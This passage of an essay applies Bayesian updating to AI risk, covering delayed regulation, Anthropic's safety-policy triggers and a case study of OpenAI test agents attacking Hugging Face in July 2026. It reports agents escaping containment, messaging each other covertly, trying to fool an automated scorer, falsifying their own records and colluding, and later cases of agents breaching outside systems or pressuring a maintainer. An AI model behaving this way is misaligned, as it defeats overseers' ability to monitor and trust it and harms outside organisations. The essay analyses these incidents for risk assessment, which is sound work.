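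People have used this argument to postpone action on climate change, since money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered. The OECD points out that warming may be irreversible too, so the calculation has to include the damage done during the delay. In AI policy, too, both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. A government can repeal a safety rule, but companies won't recover what they spent complying with it. If the government waits, nobody can recall a model after its developer has published the files needed to run it, and nobody can undo a catastrophe.

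"Wait for more evidence" may therefore be a better argument for delaying the release of an AI system than for delaying its regulation. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that nobody can scale back. People learn about it both by expanding it and by letting time pass. In the model, restraint today preserves the option of halting tomorrow if bad news arrives, and the best protection against the worst case is a limit on how fast the technology may grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman similarly conclude that gradual adoption is best for society when it can learn about the risks over time.

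Some evidence about AI comes only from building and using it, though, and a company or country that holds back may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Waiting also does little good if nobody uses the time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator who wants to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to development. In his scenario, without any safety research, the most advanced system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator allows. A developer that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17 months to reach the allowed level. The regulator allows 30 months for the whole of development. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the developer would need at least 34 months and the regulator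 could not meet both limits.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the harms of early regulation often add up steadily, whereas the harms of delay often multiply, because AI systems are connected to so much else. This is plausible for a danger that spreads or reinforces itself, but less clear for a rule that might entrench a few large companies, since the harm from that early mistake can also grow.

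### Deciding now and acting later

If the safeguard costs 10.5 units, Lena shouldn't buy it today, but she can commit today to buying it if the warning comes. This commitment pairs a conditional forecast with an action. Her 10% already includes the possibility of the warning, so she is delaying only the purchase. She isn't putting off a change in her beliefs that she can foresee, which was the mistake of the person who said she would worry when an AI broke out of its tests.

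If the safeguard costs 5 units and she can cancel it for a refund, she should instead buy it now and promise to cancel if the warning hasn't come by a certain date. Politicians seem to find it more natural to promise action after a disaster than to promise to end a precaution after a quiet period, but when a warning is very likely to come, promising to end the precaution often makes more sense.

An ideal reasoner whose goals never change does not need to commit in advance, because she will do what she planned when the time comes. Commitments help people who expect to be under pressure, for example because the warning might come a week before a product launch. They also let others prepare. If Lena thinks there is an 86% chance she will need the safeguard, she should probably start now on any part of it that takes years to build.

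Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) offers a way to tell a plan from procrastination. Using the AI researcher Stuart Russell's example of learning that aliens will land in thirty years, Yudkowsky argues that anyone who proposes to do nothing yet should be able to produce a schedule of what to do and when to start. He had noticed that people who planned to donate to his research institute "next year" were often still planning to donate "next year" a year later.

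Lena also has to predict whether she will keep her promise. Even if waiting has no other drawback, committing to buy the 5-unit safeguard after the warning beats buying it today only if there is at least a 96% chance that she or her successor will follow through rather than explain the warning away. Yudkowsky would put the chance of explaining it away far above 4%. He argues that an institution that ignores today's evidence will probably mishandle the next warning too, because one that could respond well would mostly be doing the right things already.

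### Triggers in AI companies' safety policies

AI developers have made commitments of this kind since September 2023, when Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a dangerous level of capability before adequate protections were ready. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them for their laws.

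The trigger in these policies is usually an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and developers test for it before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

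Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models systematically for misalignment, and publish a risk report that an outside expert reviews. It also recommends that every developer in this position make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. But it says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

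That is a weaker promise than the one from 2023. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The person who led the revision wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

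A company can also keep a trigger and reinterpret it. The test for doubled progress requires an estimate of how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help, and Anthropic makes that estimate itself, though the word "plausible" makes the threshold easier to meet. The company can also rewrite the threshold before a model reaches it. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Some revisions are improvements, since nobody could have defined these abilities well in 2023. But an outsider will find it hard to tell an improvement from an excuse, especially if the change comes just before a release. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes this point in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He criticises the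 company for giving up its hard commitments, but thinks doing so openly is more honest than quietly breaking them later.

Several of Clara's precautions would help here, such as dates, written near misses and an outside judge. A company could also promise that any change to a trigger will take effect only after six months, so that it can't redefine a threshold its next model is about to cross. It also helps if the promised action will still look sensible when the time comes. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adjustable speed limit meets this condition because, in their model, the regulator never has a reason to abandon it.

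Anthropic's behaviour in late 2026 is mixed evidence about how much the old pledge mattered. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from November that the company had activated part of its policy. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic therefore paused releases nine months after dropping its promise to pause. But the new pause covers general release, whereas the old pledge also covered development, and nobody outside the company could have relied on the new pause in advance.

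### Why an expected event can still change what people do

Alexander's most important exception was that an event can help people act together. Many people in Hollywood knew that powerful men there abused women, and some knew about the producer Harvey Weinstein. Insiders learned little when the allegations against him became public in 2017. But everyone who wanted to act could now see that the others were ready too, and the #MeToo movement followed.

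Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose a hundred legislators all privately favour an AI safety bill, but each will support it in public only if she expects at least fifty others to. If each expects only ten, the bill fails. Then an AI break-out becomes front-page news. Each legislator knows that the others have seen the news and are wondering what everyone else will do, so each now expects a majority to support the bill, and it passes. This can happen without anyone changing her credence in a catastrophe.

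A legislator who thought a break-out was 86% likely could even have forecast that the bill would probably pass one day. But her forecast wouldn't have been enough to pass it early, because the other legislators weren't yet ready to support it.

Yudkowsky argues in a 2017 essay that AI will never provide an occasion clear enough for this. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to people not wanting to look foolish by panicking. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but it makes leaving socially acceptable.

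He predicts that signs of approaching *artificial general intelligence*, or AI with the full range of human abilities, will always be like smoke. Someone will always be able to argue that a new achievement only shows the task was easier than people thought, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Grace (2021) restates this as the claim that no development will prove the problem clearly enough for everyone to know that alarm is acceptable.

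Yudkowsky suggests imagining that everyone else shares our present credence and agrees on what to do about it. If acting would then feel easy, we are waiting for other people to join us rather than for more evidence.

The summer of 2026 was a good test of his prediction. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, people did begin to act together. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) describes an open letter in which AI company employees called for slower progress, and a bill that would require large developers to be able to shut their models down. One of its sponsors cited the attack as a reason for the bill. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called the employees' letter "very important". This public support from inside the industry suggests that asking for a slowdown had become less embarrassing than Yudkowsky expected at this stage.

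But not everyone treated the attack as a warning. When reporters asked Altman whether the attack had come up in his meetings with legislators, he answered "not really". Many technology companies were signing another open letter, in favour of AI models that anyone can download. The policy analyst Dean Ball thought AI policy was divided mainly between people who considered that letter the most important event of the week and people who considered the attack more important. Some critics admitted that the attack had gone almost exactly as worried people had predicted, while others repeated their old arguments. Mowshowitz also quotes a commentator who had seen private messages in which two of the four leading AI chief executives said they would like to slow down if everyone did. Their wish to do so was not common knowledge.

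So Yudkowsky seems to have been right that people would keep arguing about what the signs meant, and too pessimistic about how many would act anyway. (His claim was also mainly about whether people would agree that general AI was *near*, and an attack can show that AI is dangerous without settling that.)

People can set up an alarm for AI in advance, just as they install fire alarms. If several governments and developers publicly agree that a certain event will trigger a certain action, then when it happens each will know that the others are about to act, even if they still disagree about what the event proves. Anthropic's policy includes a limited version of this, with some commitments that apply only when the company is confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same. For the alarm to work, the companies would also have to agree on who decides that it has gone off.

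## Reading a warning that was expected: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

Anyone who had said "I will worry when an AI breaks out of its test environment" saw that happen in July 2026. If she had thought it 80% likely, as in our first example, the fact of the break-out alone should have raised her credence in a catastrophe only from 25% to 30%. But the news also included many details, and people disagreed about how much of it anyone had expected.

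### The attack

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model with no planned release, could exploit software flaws. The models worked as *agents*, meaning that each copy pursued a task on its own over many steps. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the most the models could do. It later reported that agents got past the controls on their internet access from 8 July onwards. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and publicly disclosed the incident two days later.

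*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents worked together. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them later joined the attack.

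Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read the records of their work and reject any answers obtained improperly. So they tried to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up that check. The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own records. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained falsified actions, all on a small scale.

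These figures are approximate because three people had far too much material to analyze and had to leave much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their wording.

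### What people had expected

The day after OpenAI's announcement, the research group Epoch AI published *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which asks whether we should have seen the attack coming. It concludes that the exact details would have been hard to predict but that the models' ability to carry out such an attack was no surprise. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company's network, a task that would take human experts several working days. Epoch AI wrote this with hindsight, but the test results predate the attack.

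Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August, goes further and argues that little about the attack was new. It lists earlier incidents that most people had ignored or forgotten:

| When | Incident | Did people direct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reported November 2025 | Chinese state hackers used Anthropic's Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several attacks | Yes |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | An attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records | Yes |
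| Reported April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages | They told it to escape, but not to post |
| Reported May 2026 | During a break-in at a Mexican water utility, Claude picked out the physical control systems as a target | They directed the break-in, but had not planned to attack those systems |
| Reported July 2026 | A ransomware attacker called JadePuffer appeared to use AI from start to finish | Someone presumably set it going |

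Most of these incidents are evidence of what AI systems *can* do. Someone who had followed them should have been nearly sure by July that AI could carry out most of a serious cyberattack. These incidents are much weaker evidence about whether an AI would start an attack that nobody wanted.

There was some evidence about that too. About a month before the attack, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in METR's tests more often than any model it had measured before. Epoch AI also mentions a smaller case like the July attack, in which the UK institute accidentally gave a model an impossible task and the model tried to get into the system running the test.

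The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran exercises in April and June 2025 in which participants responded to a loss of control at an AI company. In February 2026 it published a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places the July attack at level 2, for incidents that spread from a test environment to real systems and show several worrying signs at once. IST had defined the level before the attack, so it couldn't adjust the definition to fit. But the scale doesn't include a probability of reaching level 2 or a credence to adopt afterwards, so it provides only part of a conditional forecast.

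Dated predictions of the attack itself seem rare. One commenter on an online forum called the attack terribly easy to predict, but had not recorded a prediction when another commenter asked to see it. The second commenter knew of only one person who had recorded one, Seth Herd.

People inside OpenAI had less reason to be surprised. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an employee who said that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI didn't have to tell the public about them, because California and New York require AI companies to report only safety incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

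This matters for anyone who had taken comfort from a lack of bad news. Suppose an escape has a 90% chance of happening in a given year if developers' safeguards are weak and a 30% chance if they are strong, and someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that they are weak. If the public always hears of escapes, a year without news should lower her estimate to 12.5%. If the public hears of only one in five escapes, it should lower her estimate only to 47%.

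### What an investigator got wrong

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, has worried about AI takeover for years, and the attack still surprised her. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had wrong when she began:

- *Scale.* She had thought that a few agents broke out separately, or that one agent had started several helpers.
- *Communication.* She had read that agents left notes for each other and assumed that this might be a garbled account of something ordinary.
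- *Motives.* She had thought they wanted to steal the answers to the test.
- *Mutual help.* Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, often after pressure from the others.
- *Concealment.* She had never seen agents make sophisticated attempts to cover up their misbehaviour.

She formed these expectations after OpenAI's first announcement, so she already knew that agents had broken out and attacked a company. Her surprises were about the details, so for each one we have to ask how much more likely it is if AI is dangerous than if it isn't.

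The scale is probably the weakest evidence of the five. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and many of them faced the same problem, so a large group is less surprising once they could communicate. The concealment seems to be stronger evidence. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, not a person, but people would have relied on the same records. Their motives could count either way. Undermining a whole grading system is more ambitious than stealing answers, but the agents were only trying to pass a test.

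Cotra compared the attack with known cases from six months earlier in which AI systems cheated to get a better score. She wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way" from those to a full AI takeover. Readers asked how a takeover would happen. One listed possible routes, including superhuman persuasion, a biological weapon and a sudden robot coup, and thought most of them wouldn't be available within six months. Cotra then explained that she thinks in six months agents will probably be *able* to keep a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. A takeover could follow later, as the company hands more of its work to them. Another reader doubted that "rogue" was the right word for systems that were trying very hard to finish a task.

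The "50%" in Cotra's conclusion measures how far we are toward a takeover, not how likely she thinks one is. Someone could agree that we are halfway there and put the chance of going the rest of the way at 2%, or at 60%. We can't use conservation of expected evidence to judge whether Cotra reacted correctly unless she also gives her credence in a takeover before and after.

### Fear, familiarity and relief

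*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who works for an AI safety organisation but had found it ridiculous that an AI might break out of a laboratory during a test. They had put the risk of doom at 5 to 15%, "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way". After the attack, they came to think we are heading for a serious loss of control unless society responds, though they think it probably will. Their reasons were that the attack seemed to show that models are not aligned underneath their safeguards, that OpenAI had been more reckless than the writer had thought possible, and that there might be much less time than they had assumed. But they also describe losing an assumption that had protected them emotionally.

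Others felt they had seen such an incident before. The Digital Spirits essay describes other people's surprise as the most surprising part. It suggests that this incident may have caught people's attention partly because OpenAI and Anthropic presented such events as important, whereas Anthropic had put the April escape deep inside a 244-page document. The essay concedes in a footnote that the incident was new in one respect, since OpenAI's model had found and used a previously unknown security flaw.

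Tomas Pueyo listed reasons for both more and less concern in Uncharted Territories' *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* (2026). The reasons for more concern were that an AI had done what people worried about AI had predicted, which he thought made their other predictions more likely, and that OpenAI had taken days to notice. The reasons for less concern were that the danger had come from one of a few closely watched companies rather than from a model anyone can download, and that he thought a really capable AI would have solved the tasks instead of cheating. This last reason looks weaker since METR's report, because many of the tasks had no solution. Pueyo concluded that his probability of doom had probably fallen, since people finally seemed to be reacting.

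The available surveys can't tell us how much the attack changed people's credences on average. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), which appeared within a week of OpenAI's announcement, reports that 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years from 18 of 24 AI risks. But IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* shows that the researchers surveyed the experts in late 2025, before the attack. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Nearly two years passed between those surveys, so the attack may have had little to do with the rise.

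The Forecasting Research Institute's survey about AI disasters is the best starting point because it closed a month before the attack. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance to a smaller disaster by 2050 (50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage), and the median member of the public gave it 35%. Forecasters named cyberattacks as one of the most likely causes. The attack on Hugging Face was far too small to count as such a disaster, but it should affect the estimate. The institute would have to ask the same people the same questions again to learn by how much.

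### The update, claim by claim

"AI is dangerous" is too vague a claim to update on, because different parts of the story bear on different dangers. We can split it into five claims and go through the attack in order, asking how likely each part was given the parts before it, so that we don't count the same evidence twice.

All the numbers in this exercise are illustrations. The first row gives the chance of such an attempt coming to light within the year.

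| Claim | What happened | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inclination:* the strongest models tend to break serious rules when a task is hard | Many agents tried to get out and attack a company | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| *Weak safeguards:* developers' test environments often fail to hold such models | The agents got out | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| *Capability:* agents can carry out a serious attack without human help | The attack succeeded | 50% | 0.5% | 100 |
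| *Slow detection:* developers often take days to notice | OpenAI noticed six days after the attack ended | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| *Weak response:* companies and governments will not act on warnings in time | They reacted strongly within weeks | 40% | 80% | 1/2 |

The first row is the hardest to judge. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model* stresses that more than half of the agents involved joined the attack and that none of them informed a human. But the 1,200 agents involved were the ones, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, that had found the message board, usually while looking for a way to cheat, so they were not a random sample. They were also copies of two models and read each other's messages, so 700 agents are not 700 independent pieces of evidence. If we treated them as independent and gave each a likelihood ratio of just 1.1, the combined ratio would be about 10²⁹,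 which is absurd.

The attempt may also have a more innocent, or at least narrower, explanation. The research model had trained during a period when agents were already exchanging messages and getting onto the internet, so it may have picked up unusually bad habits. The table therefore gives the attempt a 10% chance even if the strongest models don't generally have this inclination. In a LessWrong forum discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, readers also noted that one agent refused to take part because it judged the plan malicious.

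In the second row, the safeguards look worse once we know what happened before the attack. OpenAI reports that its staff saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in May. An alert on 27 June led them to another case, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down, fixed what they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The attack began within days. Still, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Booth that an environment with a connection for downloading software was never truly sealed. A better-designed test might have held the same models, so the failure is stronger evidence about how developers contain models in practice than about how well they could contain them.

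The evidence of slow detection also has limits. According to Booth's source, OpenAI didn't monitor test runs by default, though it carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform. OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the attack. If so, the ratio of 4 applies to experiments inside companies and should be lower for products.

The public response is evidence in the other direction. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists questions from Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures by two other developers and a bill to ban superintelligence. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that more than a thousand people signed the letter from AI company employees, which warned that some of the companies may be close to fully automating AI research. Strong words are common after scandals, so the table gives this reaction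 a 40% chance even if companies and governments will not do enough.

Suppose two readers accept all the ratios but start from different credences. Marta is worried about AI, and Nils is a sceptic. Both think that the five claims are independent, and that a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening if all five are true and no chance otherwise.

| | Marta before | Marta after | Nils before | Nils after |
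|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination | 80% | 95% | 20% | 56% |
| Weak safeguards | 80% | 92% | 40% | 67% |
| Capability | 95% | 99.9% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Slow detection | 70% | 90% | 40% | 73% |
| Weak response | 70% | 54% | 40% | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 15% | 21% | 0.5% | 3.4% |

Nils's credence in a catastrophe grows more than sixfold and Marta's by less than half, though in percentage points Marta moves further.

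Capability has by far the largest likelihood ratio in the table but contributes the least to the rise in Marta's probability, because she was already nearly sure of it. If Nils had treated the attack only as evidence of capability, his probability would have risen from 0.5% to only 0.6%. So even if Epoch AI is right that the capability was expected, Nils would be wrong to conclude that the attack should hardly change his probability.

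By Marta's own figures, the chance that agents would try, get out and succeed within the year was only about 10%. She may still feel that she saw the attack coming, since each step seemed likely enough to her. Nils would have put the chance of all three at less than 3%.

If no such attempt had come to light that year, Marta should have lowered her credence in the inclination from 80% to 69%, and Nils his from 20% to 12%.

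The 3.4% depends on Nils's assumptions. He would end up at 2% if he decided that, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards and set impossible tasks, the attempt had a 25% chance even if the strongest models have no general inclination to break rules. He might also doubt that the claims are independent, since weak safeguards and slow detection could both come from carelessness and so be true or false together. If he gives that carelessness a prior of 40% and keeps the same ratios, his credence in a catastrophe goes from 1.3% to 6.2%. Both figures are higher than before, but the growth is smaller, because a catastrophe no longer requires two separate things to go wrong. In each version his credence rises severalfold and stays below 10%.

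### Which reactions the theorem criticises

The writer who felt the risk for the first time did not give a new probability. Suppose it rose from 10% to 40%. That rise requires a total likelihood ratio of six, and by the 1/x rule the writer should have given it at most a 25% chance beforehand. Someone who had found the whole idea ridiculous could easily meet both conditions.

The earlier 5 to 15% is harder to justify under the theorem. By June, anyone could read about the April escape and GPT-5.6 Sol's record of cheating, and a person who works on AI safety was well placed to do so. Some of this update was therefore months late. The writer could have made part of the change in June by spending an hour imagining a break-out. The fright itself adds no evidence, as we saw with gut reactions, but the surprise at OpenAI's conduct may well deserve weight.

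Someone who wasn't surprised by the attack can keep their earlier estimate only if it already reflected what they expected. Marta could say she expected most of this, but Nils can't use her expectation to justify his own estimate, just as Ben couldn't use Ada's. If Nils expected agents to behave like this because models will do almost anything to finish a hard task, then he already believed one of the five claims, and his credence in a catastrophe should have been higher before the attack. Bad engineering is a reasonable explanation of how the agents got out, but it doesn't explain why they tried to.

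Pueyo's lower probability of doom is consistent with the theorem, though it may look like the strangest reaction. In our example, the response lowers Marta's credence to 21%, from the 28% she would have reached without it. We assumed that the response is twice as likely if companies and governments will act in time as if they won't. For Marta's credence to fall below the 15% she started with, it would have to be almost four times as likely. For Nils's to fall below his starting point, it would have to be about seventeen times as likely. So the attack could reassure someone who had long expected AI to misbehave and had feared that nobody would care, but it could hardly reassure a sceptic. Pueyo should also have been ready to become more worried if people had barely reacted. And if he had already expected them to react this strongly after a first serious incident, the reaction shouldn't have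 lowered his estimate at all.

Cotra also writes in her post that the attack might be the last warning this clear, because later agents could hide their tracks better. If she is right and 2027 passes without another clear warning, that will be weak evidence of safety, but, as with Gaia's good life, it can't be evidence of danger.

### The incidents that came out afterwards

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. According to IST, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had got into outside organisations' systems. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported 17 unsanctioned actions by agents in its own tests, and on 6 August Meta disclosed another case. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which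 agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

We should expect a burst of disclosures after a first scandal, whether or not such incidents are becoming more common. The earliest of Anthropic's cases dated from April, and the company found them because it went looking. Someone who followed the news as it came out might have thought that AI systems had suddenly started to escape everywhere, so the dates of the incidents are a better guide to the trend than the dates of the reports.

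The incidents also differ in how much evidence they add. In Anthropic's three cases, Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a mistake in the setup. In one, Claude reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, then decided that the environment was staged and went ahead. That is worrying, but an AI with no inclination to harm outsiders might have made the same error, so these cases should change Nils's 56% for inclination very little. The rate of six runs in 141,006 isn't very reassuring either, since most runs may have offered no way out of the test environment.

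The UK institute's report should matter more to him. Fifteen of the 17 actions came from an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards against misuse, so the setting was again unusual. But Nils had partly explained the July attack by the bad habits of a single OpenAI prototype, which can't explain what another company's model did. If he gives the report a likelihood ratio of 2, his credence rises to 71% for the inclination and 4.3% for a catastrophe.

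Nils can prepare for the next piece of news in the same way. On Metaculus, 14 forecasters give a 7% chance that someone will confirm before 2027 that the agents in the July attack copied any of OpenAI's model weights, the files needed to run a model. Nils is at 4.3%, so conservation of expected evidence would let him go as high as 62% after such a confirmation. That limit hardly constrains him, so he has to decide what he would think. If he settles on 15%, he should expect to be at about 3.5% if the year ends without a confirmation.
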